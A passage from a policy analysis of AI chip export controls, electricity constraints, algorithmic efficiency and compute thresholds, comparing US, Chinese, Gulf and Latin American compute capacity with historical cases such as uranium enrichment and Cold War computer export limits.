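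Old chips are worth most in places with plenty of electricity. A three-year-old chip needs 2.7 times as much power as a new one for the same work, but electricity is such a small part of the cost of computing that a buyer with spare power may accept the extra use. The supply of used chips could be very large. Smith and colleagues count just over seven million AI accelerators shipped in the United States in 2024, including about five million GPUs, mostly H100s and H200s. Their owners would retire them around 2029 after five years of use, or as early as 2027 after three. That one year of shipments would supply about five times as many used GPUs as the roughly one million new ones IFP thinks China can buy under the current cap.

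Export limits on a chip stay the same as it ages. An H100 has the same total processing performance (TPP) after five years as when it was new, so shipping it to China still requires a license. Used chips are harder to track because Nvidia knows its first customers but may not know who buys from them. They may also lack a built-in location check, which would leave officials to rely on inventories.

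In *Part III* of their study of security devices built into AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose a census of existing chips, using manufacturers' records and any government registries. Inspectors would then make random visits to check that registered owners still had their chips. Aarne and Petrie expect the census to reach nearly every data center chip without much difficulty, because a few multinational companies hold most of them in a limited number of places. Such coverage is less likely once a large resale market exists, so governments would do well to take the census before owners start reselling their chips from 2024.

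### How fast algorithms improve

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a model. They combined 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then related capability, C, to training compute, F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

In this equation, k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since models of the same generation share data and methods. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e<sup>0.297 ÷ 0.168</sup>, or about six, each year.

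The estimate is very uncertain. Each Llama generation supplied only four models, and the estimated rate is four or five for the first two generations but 20 for Llama 3.1. The full range runs from one, which would mean no progress, to 50. A sixfold gain is plausible, but the exact number is too imprecise to base a regulation on.

The same model gives a rough estimate of how a hard limit on compute would affect AI progress. Leading AI models gained 0.55 units of capability a year, and algorithms alone could provide about 0.3 of that. If a shortage of chips or power froze the size of training runs, AI models might still improve at about half their usual speed. Progress would probably be slower than that, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms.

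### What this does to compute thresholds

Many AI rules apply only to models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. A training run of that size would take about 29,000 H200 chips 100 days if they ran at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. Using Epoch's figures for overhead, the site would need 50 megawatts, far less than the gigawatt sites now under construction.

In December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less compute than this. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains in capability, but also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

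backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum post, called this bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters, since smaller unmonitored ones might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more. That is a fair correction, but a model doesn't have to be a company's largest to be dangerous.

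Progress in algorithms can quickly make a fixed chip threshold outdated. The American rule on remote access starts at about 760 H200s, a cluster that would need more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the same cluster could train a model as capable as one that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today in about 107 days after two years of progress and 18 days after three. At a fourfold rate, it would take 60 days after three years.

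Since June, Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> for large developers. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said that 10<sup>26</sup> alone would miss some capable models and had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. At a sixfold annual gain, the tenfold reduction offsets about 15 months of progress, so regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold. Each reduction would also cover more harmless models. Limiting the rule to large developers reduces this problem but leaves out small developers who train dangerous models.

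Kaplan was responding to a different proposal, made by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Under it, AI companies would set limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before it learns to act as an assistant. They would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Better algorithms don't weaken a limit on loss, because loss measures a result instead of an input. But pretraining loss doesn't capture what models learn later through reinforcement learning, including much of their skill at coding and science.

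### Can any physical control keep up?

Critics of chip controls argue that better algorithms will make the controls obsolete. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, because developers can get more from the hardware they have. Its main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a competitive model at a much lower price than its American rivals.

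DeepSeek is weaker evidence than it seems because its engineers still had good chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that it reportedly used a few thousand H800s, which have nearly the same processor as the H100 but slower connections. DeepSeek's engineers found ways around the slower connections.

Chatham House instead recommends several layers of control. These include compute thresholds, which the same progress in algorithms would weaken. Its proposals to restrict who can use advanced models and to check who accesses them through the cloud should last longer, because they don't depend on how much compute training takes.

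Aarne and Petrie reply that algorithms that improve small training runs usually improve large ones too. Whoever has more compute should therefore stay ahead, even as everyone's models improve. They conclude that governments should try to govern the frontier as it moves and renegotiate thresholds regularly, instead of defending a fixed limit forever.

Large developers may benefit more than small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) writes that many new methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In Davidson's invented example, a method improves efficiency by 10% in a run of 10<sup>20</sup> operations and fourfold in a run of 10<sup>25</sup>. Ho and colleagues assumed equal gains at every scale because they lacked the data to test this. If Davidson is right, small clusters will catch up with today's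 models more slowly than the sixfold rate implies.

AI companies' spending also supports the reply. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At $2.40 per chip-hour, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations costs about $170 million, so that quarter's spending could pay for nearly 60 of them. Most of the money must therefore go to other things, chiefly running models for customers and testing new ideas. A company cut off from chips could still train a capable model, but it would serve fewer users and run fewer experiments.

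This reply works when a government wants to preserve a lead, but it doesn't help much when a capability is dangerous in anyone's hands, because the compute needed to reach it keeps falling. Aarne and Petrie expect the leaders to use their stronger models to build defenses. That seems plausible for software flaws, which defenders can find and fix first, but less so where attacking is much easier than defending.

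The objection, where it is sound, applies to power as much as to chips. A training run that needs a sixth of the operations also needs a sixth of the electricity on the same hardware. A limit in watts erodes faster than one in TPP, because new chips also do more per watt. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and chips by 40%, the power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 8.4 a year. After three years, a result that now takes 50 megawatts would take about 84 kilowatts, less than one of today's large Blackwell racks can draw. Scale-dependent algorithms would slow this down, but a government that switched from controlling chips to controlling grid connections would still face the problem.

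### Why total power use keeps rising

A short question to a free chatbot uses less energy than a microwave running for ten seconds, according to Epoch AI, yet the power that data centers need has roughly doubled every year. Smith and colleagues expect American data centers to use 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 192 in 2024, which would raise their share of the country's electricity from 4.7% to 11.8%. The estimate for 2030 ranges from 521 to 843 terawatt-hours and doesn't account for whether the grid can supply that much.

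Demand for computing has grown faster than efficiency. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If those chips do 40% more computing per watt each year, the electricity needed to run each quarter's sales still grows about 1.8-fold a year.

Economists call it a rebound when efficiency makes something cheaper and people use more of it. Lower electricity bills can explain only a small part of the growth in AI. A chip that is 40% more efficient needs 29% less electricity for the same work, but at Houston prices that saving makes computing less than 1% cheaper. The falling cost of chips matters much more. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that 16-bit performance per dollar rose 41% a year across all Nvidia data center GPUs. Better models have also given people more reasons to use AI.

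An operator whose site is short of power will use its whole grid connection however efficient its chips are, because any improvement in efficiency gives it more computing to sell.

The same would probably happen if operators reduced servers' idle time. Smith and colleagues assume that machines answering users will be only 20% utilized in 2030, and that idle AI servers draw 20% of their rated power. If busy servers draw their full rated power, idling accounts for 44% of the electricity these machines use. With better scheduling, operators could serve the same customers with fewer machines, but electricity use would fall only if they switched off the rest. While computing is scarce, they are more likely to find new customers for the spare machines.

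AI's electricity use would fall only if computing capacity grew by less than 40% a year, compared with about 160% now. A long fall in investment, a severe chip shortage, or customers having all the computing they want could slow growth that much. A legal cap on data center power would stop electricity use from growing, but computing capacity could still grow by about 40% a year as operators replaced their chips.

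## Country comparisons: places with ample power and limited access to chips

China comes closest to a real test of whether spare electricity can make up for inefficient chips, because it builds power plants faster than any other country and the United States has restricted its access to chips since 2022. The test is imperfect because Chinese companies stockpiled foreign parts before the controls tightened, smugglers brought in more afterwards, and the Chinese government has held back some imports that the United States allows.

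### China's electricity

China added about 540 GW of generating capacity in 2025, according to its National Energy Administration. The United States added 53 GW of large power plants and batteries, according to its Energy Information Administration. About four fifths of the Chinese additions were solar and wind. But even if grid operators could count on only a tenth of the total, China would have added 54 GW of reliable capacity, more than three times what the United States adds in a year. According to SemiAnalysis, China has added as much capacity since 2011 as the whole American grid contains.

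Powering all the AI chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026 would take about 0.5% of the generating capacity China added in 2025. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million of them. Each draws about 1.5 kilowatts of IT power, including the rest of the server and the network. Together they would need 2.3 GW, or 2.7 GW with cooling and other data center overhead (a PUE of 1.2).

China's electricity is plentiful, but it isn't unusually cheap. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reports that prices fell from an average of $90.70 per megawatt-hour in 2022 to $56 "in some regions" in 2025. This overstates the fall because it compares a national average with prices in cheaper regions. The 2025 price, equal to 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, is almost exactly the Houston price that Newkirk and colleagues used.

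Many of the new data centers are in Inner Mongolia, where land and electricity cost less and the climate is cool. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) reported in August that the energy company Envision had opened a campus planned for 2 GW in the city of Ulanqab. People's Daily Online's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) put the region's computing capacity at 363,000 petaflops, nearly four times as much as two years earlier. One petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. Both outlets are state-owned, and People's Daily Online doesn't give the precision of the operations. If they are 16-bit, the region's capacity equals that of about 367,000 H100s, a third of what the largest American data center has.

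### Huawei's data center at Horinger

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) gives the most detailed outside estimate of a Chinese AI site. Cottier and Bye, researchers at Epoch AI, used satellite images of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia to count the cooling units on and around each building. They estimated how much heat those units could remove, and from that how much power the servers could draw. One group of buildings had so little cooling that they ruled out powerful AI chips there. The other four finished buildings could support 286 megawatts of IT power.

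Water vapor over a cooling tower and colored blurs on the fans, a sign that the blades were turning, suggested to Cottier and Bye that three of the four buildings were in use. They assumed that each of the three held whichever chips Huawei was selling four months before it opened, and so estimated a total of about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

To compare these with American chips, they converted both to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed. A 910C counts as 0.76 and Nvidia's B200 and B300 as about 2.5. Horinger then has 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7% of the 1,112,000 that Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives for SpaceX's site in Memphis, Tennessee, the world's largest. Their 90% range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000, or 3% to 13% of the Memphis total. Of the other Chinese sites they found, only two are likely to match or slightly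 exceed Horinger.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's current IT power at 170 megawatts, against 946 for Colossus 2. This makes it possible to split the gap in two:

14 ≈ 5.6 (more power in use) × 2.5 (more computing per watt)

Most of the gap comes from Colossus 2 using more power, even though Horinger is in the country with more power to spare. Horinger is small because Huawei has too few chips to fill a bigger site. By August, Horinger had taken 11% of all the 910Cs made for sale. Data centers in the surrounding district fill only about 76% of their racks, which also points to a chip shortage, though some vacancy is normal in a district that is still growing.

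To match Colossus 2, Horinger would need about 1.46 million Huawei 910C chips and 2.2 GW of IT power. China could supply the electricity, but Huawei had sold only 907,000 of these chips to all customers combined by the end of March 2026.

Epoch projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents and 351 megawatts in early 2028. Its power would double, but its computing would rise by only three quarters. This is because the next building will use a newer chip, the Ascend 950DT, which does less 8-bit work per watt than Epoch credits to the 910C. Part of the difference comes from Epoch's conversion method. The 910C can't do 8-bit arithmetic natively, so Epoch compares it with the H100 on 16-bit operations, which the H100 does more slowly than 8-bit ones. Still, the projection gives no sign that Huawei is catching up in efficiency.

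### Linking many weaker chips

Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting many of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 of its 910C chips in 16 racks, with optical links between racks, so that they can work almost as one machine. Nvidia's comparable product, the GB200 NVL72, connects 72 GPUs in a single rack. Each 910C has about a third of the performance of an Nvidia GPU in that system, but the Huawei system has more than five times as many chips, so its total performance is nearly double. It also has 3.6 times the memory.

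A CloudMatrix draws 559 kilowatts and the Nvidia rack 145, according to Tom's Hardware. Enough Nvidia racks to match the CloudMatrix's computing would draw about 243 kilowatts, so the CloudMatrix uses 2.3 times as much power for the same computing. At 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra 316 kilowatts cost Huawei's customer about $155,000 a year, or $400 per chip. Epoch assumes a price of around $20,000 for Huawei's newest chip, so the extra electricity costs about 2% of the chip's price each year, which a Chinese buyer can easily afford.

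Larger systems are harder to build. Huawei planned to ship a "SuperPoD" of 8,192 chips in the last quarter of 2026 and one of 15,488 a year later. In the CloudMatrix, as in Nvidia's rack, every chip can send data to the others at full speed at the same time. Huawei can't do that with thousands of chips, so it groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod, and eight pods in the full system. Data moving between pods shares connections that may be congested. The extra switches and optical parts also use power and fail more often.

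How much slow links between chips matter depends on the workload. Many current models use a "mixture of experts," in which each piece of text passes through only a few of the model's many parts. Spreading those parts over thousands of chips gives the model more memory, and slow links do less harm because the messages between chips are mostly tiny. A model that constantly sends large amounts of data between distant chips would run badly. Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge how well the SuperPoD handles these workloads.

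Linking weak chips lets a developer use them for jobs that would otherwise need strong ones, but it doesn't produce more chips or add to the country's total computing power. Epoch expects Huawei to make about 320,000 950DTs in 2026, enough for 39 SuperPoDs that together have about as much computing power as 160,000 H100s.

### Why Huawei can't make enough

The main difficulty is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), not of processors. An earlier SemiAnalysis forecast put SMIC's capacity at 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. If Huawei got all of them, SMIC could make tens of millions of dies a year for Ascend chips, each of which needs two.

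Epoch worked out where the memory for Huawei's 2026 chips would come from. The last column below converts its figures to computing power.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory in place of HBM | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM stockpiled before the controls or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | about 330,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
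| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | about 40,000 |

Chinese HBM supports only about a seventh of the year's computing. Chinese companies built up the stockpile in late 2024, and it should run out during 2026. The smuggling estimate is speculative, because Epoch inferred it from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue.

In total, Huawei would produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. If an American power shortage left a third of Nvidia's chips idle, the rest would still have 17 times the computing power of everything Huawei made that year.

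For later years, Epoch looked at what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It splits Nvidia's lead into the amount of usable HBM each company gets and the computing power each attaches to a gigabyte of it:

lead in computing = lead in usable HBM × lead in computing per gigabyte

| Year | Lead in usable HBM | Lead in computing per gigabyte | Lead in computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 times | 2.7 times | about 200 times |
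| 2028 | 11 times | 9 times | about 100 times |

The memory gap narrows because CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding quickly. Analysts expect its HBM production to rise from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. But over the same period Nvidia's processors pull further ahead. SMIC can't buy EUV tools, so it will probably still be making chips in the 5- to 7-nanometer class in 2030, at about half the density of TSMC's best. Huawei gets most of its planned improvement by putting more silicon in each package, which Nvidia is also doing.

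By 2028, then, controls on chipmaking tools will account for more of Huawei's lag, and controls on HBM for less. The 9-fold figure is the least certain number in the table, because Nvidia may cut the memory on its 2028 chip to cope with its own memory shortage, which would raise its computing per gigabyte. That could change the split between the two factors without changing how far behind Huawei is.

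The gap is smaller for work limited by memory speed, including much of the work of generating text for users. Nvidia's lead over Huawei's domestic output in total memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read their memory, falls from 71 times in 2026 to 32 times in 2028. At Epoch's assumed prices, Huawei's 950DT offers as much bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. Huawei should therefore do better at serving models than at training them.

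### DeepSeek and the case for substitution

That is roughly what has happened at DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose models are among the best available for download. Huawei sent engineers to help it train a model called R2 on Ascend chips, but they couldn't complete a run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Ascend chips have worked better for serving models. On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek disclosed that Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) gives figures from a two-hour sample. Requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, and users typically waited 277 milliseconds for the first word, after which text arrived at about 138 tokens per second.

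Those are good speeds for a commercial service, but they somewhat overstate the Ascend chips' performance, because DeepSeek had already processed and stored most of the input from earlier requests. DeepSeek didn't say how many of the chips it was using or what share of its traffic they handled, and its code also runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The release shows that Ascend chips can serve a leading model, but not that China has enough of them.

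TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a much bigger commitment, a plan for at least 160,000 950DTs. That is half of Epoch's estimate for Huawei's 2026 production of the chip. Together they would have about the same computing power as Horinger does now. One customer can therefore use up a large part of the national chip supply while needing only about 300 megawatts.

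*The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) makes the strongest current claim that China will replace American chips. Shan and Patel argue that the two companies need each other because Huawei has chips but no leading AI lab to prove them, while DeepSeek has models but can't buy the computing it needs. DeepSeek's engineers have rewritten much of their low-level software for Huawei's Ascend chips and given it away, which makes the chips easier for others to use. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028, or even 2027, and call Huawei's software "already mature and well developed."

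Epoch describes the same software as years behind Nvidia's, but it accepts Shan and Patel's basic mechanism, in which controls push Chinese labs onto Ascend, the labs find its faults, Huawei fixes them, and the next lab has an easier time. Shan and Patel ran their own tests on a 950PR, so their account of what the chip can do deserves some weight.

It is harder to say how much of this the controls caused. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) points out that a Chinese government plan named AI hardware as a national weakness in 2017, five years before the main controls. Beijing would have paid for domestic chips anyway. But Chinese developers showed little interest in using them. More than 90% of the notable Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware. The controls gave those developers a reason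 to put up with the worse software for domestic chips, which probably sped up their switch.

### Do the controls fade around 2030?

The Council on Foreign Relations argues that the controls still work and that China's chip shortage will get worse, because its demand for computing is growing faster than its factories can expand production. Epoch's numbers support this until at least 2028. Both are consistent with the claim that DeepSeek will run mostly on Huawei chips by then, because a single developer can switch completely while the country as a whole remains very short of chips.

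The forecasts for after 2028 depend on more things going right for China. In Epoch's optimistic case, Chinese memory makers expand their HBM production 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be 14 to 20 times its 2026 output, but less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Smuggling would help less. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese makers, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

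Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack one layer of processor circuits on top of another, a method it calls LogicFolding. By 2031 it hopes to fit as many transistors into a given area as a 1.4-nanometer process would, using the older tools that SMIC already has. It is trying the method on phone chips first because they are small and run cool. The first AI chip to use it should appear in 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to stack circuits made with a much finer process. Chips made this way would cost more and use more power than true 1.4-nanometer chips.

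China's electricity would matter much more in that situation. At the 910C's efficiency, 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents would need 25 to 38 GW of IT power, compared with little more than 2 GW for Huawei's 2026 chips. Newer chips may need less, but American developers now struggle to get grid connections at this scale.

The controls will therefore probably keep China well behind through 2028, and very likely through 2030, unless the United States loosens them. They could become much less effective in the early 2030s if China learns to build EUV tools, or makes LogicFolding work in large chips, while American developers are still waiting for electricity. Both Chinese projects could easily fail or arrive late, so 2030 is better treated as the earliest plausible date for this change than the expected one.

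### What H200 sales would add

The US government could allow H200 sales to China, which could add computing power there much faster than Huawei can. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so each one sold adds one H100-equivalent.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | Facility power needed |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's 2026 output | 880,000 | about 2.7 GW |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 0.9 GW |
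| H200s allowed by the US sales cap, by IFP's estimate | 1,000,000 | 1.5 GW |
| H200s in the Council on Foreign Relations' scenario | 3,000,000 | 4.6 GW |

The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. By Epoch's figures, catching up could take longer. Huawei would make about a million H100-equivalents from Chinese memory in 2028, and it gets around 65% of CXMT's HBM. If other Chinese designers used the rest equally well, China would make about 1.5 million in total, half the number in the Council's scenario.

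The sales cap allows only about a third as many H200s as the scenario, but even that would more than double the computing power China gets from Huawei in a year. The largest of these quantities would need less than 1% of the power capacity China added in 2025, so China could immediately use almost every chip that Washington licensed.

In practice, Beijing has restricted these chips more tightly than Washington has. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and James reported allowances of up to 100,000 chips per company, which would add up to the whole million. But several of them had received only about 10,000 each by November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't approved large-scale imports. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part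 of China, so only Beijing's decision kept those chips off the mainland.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17 Colette Kress, who had replaced Jensen Huang as chief executive a week earlier, said shipments had stopped and the company had no plans for more. She didn't explain why.

The stored chips have more than seven times the computing power of Horinger. If Beijing released them, China would gain the equivalent of about two thirds of a year of Huawei's production within months. Chinese officials are giving that up to protect a market for Huawei and its domestic rivals, even though Chinese companies want more computing than they can get. They could reverse this choice quickly if domestic production disappointed them. An estimate of how well export controls are working in 2026 therefore has to account for China causing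 part of the shortage itself.

### The Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia also have energy to spare and make no advanced chips, but they have tried to get American ones by agreement. In May 2025 the UAE and the Trump administration announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 is building. Reuters reported that the preliminary terms would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies would put the rest in their data centers in the UAE. The UAE also promised to invest in data centers in the United States and to bring its security rules closer to American ones.

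Saudi Arabia worked through Humain, an AI company owned by its sovereign wealth fund. That same month, Humain announced a first order of 18,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, part of a plan for up to 500 megawatts of data centers over five years.

The licenses that followed were much smaller than the announcements. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s if they met security and reporting requirements. Even so, each license covers about 87,500 H100-equivalents, at 2.5 per chip, which is slightly more than Huawei has running at Horinger. Each license's chips would need only about 75 megawatts of IT power at Colossus 2's efficiency. If the UAE received 500,000 GB300s in a year, it would gain 40% more computing than Huawei produces for all its customers in 2026.

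Gulf buyers accept American conditions because Huawei can barely supply China, and its chips would use far more of the electricity that the Gulf hopes to use for computing. G42 had already begun phasing out Chinese hardware before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The November 2026 rule restored license requirements for the country groups that include the UAE and Saudi Arabia, as Morrison Foerster describes, so neither country can count on future deliveries without American approval.

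A power shortage in the United States would strengthen the Gulf's position. American companies with chips they couldn't power at home would need somewhere to put them, and a country with a finished gigawatt campus could ask for something in return, such as a larger share for its own companies or fewer inspections. The American government would still decide who gets the chips, and the Gulf would still have no comparable supplier, but the United States would have to negotiate conditions that it could previously set on its own.

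The timing of conditions therefore matters. The United States can ask for the most before the chips leave and before its own companies have spent billions on buildings in Abu Dhabi. Afterwards it can threaten to withhold the next generation of chips, but that matters much less to a customer satisfied with what it has than to one that wants to stay at the frontier.

### Brazil and Mexico

Most governments that want their own AI are planning something far smaller. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) examined what it would take for Brazil or Mexico to train a national language model on 10 trillion tokens of text. It compared Nvidia's H100 with the older A100, and a 90-day training run with a 150-day one.

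Every version stayed below the export limits that the study considered and within what local electrical infrastructure could support. The main obstacle was the cost of training, which would be $8 million to $14 million with H100s and $19 million to $32 million with A100s, because the older chips do less work each and use more energy. A longer run needs fewer chips at once, so the study recommends training for longer where hardware is limited. Waiting another two months is practical for a government that only wants a usable model in its own language, but usually not for a company racing to release the best model.

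Better chips would therefore save these projects money, but a limit on the number of chips would hardly affect them. An American power shortage would also hardly affect them, except by freeing some older chips for resale at lower prices.

Since the study, the November 2026 rule has added Brazil, but not Mexico, to the countries where advanced chips need a license. A Brazilian university could therefore have the money and electricity for a few hundred H100s and still have to wait for a US licensing decision.

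## Historical cases of a bottleneck moving

AI chip controls are too new to show what happens to them when another input becomes scarcer, but three older cases give some idea. Uranium enrichment needed as much electricity as a large city, but a better method later needed very little. The United States restricted exports of powerful computers, but ordinary processors later became as powerful. Bitcoin miners could buy their specialized chips freely, so they chose where to work based on electricity.

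### Uranium enrichment

Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, but a weapon typically needs a concentration of about 90%. The United States came to rely on gaseous diffusion, in which compressors push uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. Molecules containing uranium-235 are slightly lighter and pass through slightly more often, so each barrier enriches the gas a little.

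The compressors use an enormous amount of electricity. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes an estimate by Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT, that wartime enrichment used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. According to IEER (2005), an American research institute, the government chose Tennessee for its Oak Ridge diffusion plant partly because coal and hydroelectric plants there could supply the power.

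The US government kept the method secret, but the need for so much power was also a barrier. It made foreign plants easier to find and measure, too. Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture* describes how the CIA did this. In August 1958 Charles Reeves, who had once managed Boston's electricity supply, found a photograph in a Soviet magazine of the control room for the Urals power grid. Censors had covered the names and meters on the wall display. Over several months, Reeves worked out what the display showed by comparing it with 103 references in Soviet newspapers and journals, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war, about 25 local photographs, and pictures taken from balloons.

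In April 1959 Reeves estimated that the enrichment plant at Verkh Neyvinsk received 1,000 megawatts, give or take 15%. Photographs from a U-2 spy plane three months later showed that his estimate was about 10% too high. Because a plant's output was "directly proportional" to its power use, the CIA also learned from the estimate roughly how much bomb material the Soviet Union was making.

The Verkh Neyvinsk plant was easier to find because it used so much of the region's electricity. A later CIA study, *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR*, put the region's total generating capacity at about 6,500 megawatts, so the plant used roughly a seventh of it.

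Gas centrifuges ended this advantage. A centrifuge spins the gas so fast that the heavier molecules collect near the wall, and it does the same work with about a fiftieth of the electricity. A centrifuge plant with Verkh Neyvinsk's output would have needed about 20 megawatts. Reeves's margin of error was 150 megawatts, so the same method would have missed it. Kemp estimated that a plant making enough material for one bomb a year could fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator. In 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

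The older diffusion plants kept running for decades. Urenco, a European company that sells centrifuge enrichment, dates from 1971. But France ran a diffusion plant from 1978, and its centrifuge replacement began commercial operation only in 2011, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*. Power use therefore remained a good guide to some declared plants long after it stopped being a reliable way to find secret ones.

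Centrifuges also spread despite secrecy. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for Urenco in the Netherlands, copied the company's centrifuge designs. Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* recounts how Khan used the copies and his European contacts to build a plant in Pakistan. Governments came to rely on restricting specialized components and inspecting declared plants.

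Kemp thinks restricting technology no longer works against nuclear proliferation. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports Kemp's finding that access to technology stopped being a constraint in the 1970s and 1980s, and that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with very few people and resources. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp also argues that centrifuges make a secret program "enormously difficult" to detect. Nearly every country could build the basic 1960s design, even without foreign help or materials that export controls could cover. Kemp therefore wants policy to focus on why countries seek nuclear weapons.

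The history supports much of this, but Khan's reliance on stolen designs and European suppliers suggests that foreign help still saved Pakistan a lot of time. Component controls could have delayed the program even if they couldn't have stopped it. Kemp's emphasis on motives also helps explain why few countries have nuclear weapons even though many could build centrifuges.

Inspections have a different weakness, because an inspector who comes once a month could arrive too late. Goldston, Walker and Glaser, in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, consider a commercial plant that normally makes reactor fuel. If its operator reconfigured an eighth of its capacity, the plant could produce enough weapons-usable uranium for roughly 17 bombs a month.

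### Computer export controls

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated limits on computer sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee known as CoCom, which they dissolved in 1994. The United States kept its own limits, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). MTOPS indicates a computer's raw speed but not how fast it runs a given program, according to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO).

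From January 1996, the rules sorted countries into four tiers. Japan and most of Western Europe faced no license requirement, while countries such as Iran and Libya could buy almost nothing. The third tier included China, Russia, India and Israel, and its limits rose quickly.

| Date | Speed above which sales to the third tier needed a license (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| Before 1996 | 1,500 for most exports |
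| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| Mid-2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| By January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The figures up to August 2000 come from GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), the 85,000 limit from The Register (2001), and the last increase from GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). The limit for civilian buyers rose 27-fold in six years, or about 73% a year. Nvidia's data center chips have since improved at close to that rate, so a modern performance threshold would have to rise about as fast to restrict only the newest chips.

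Officials set the limits based on what manufacturers were about to sell. In August 2000, the fastest mass-market processor reached 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. Industry expected an eight-processor computer of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early in 2001. The administration considered such machines impossible to control, so it set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS.

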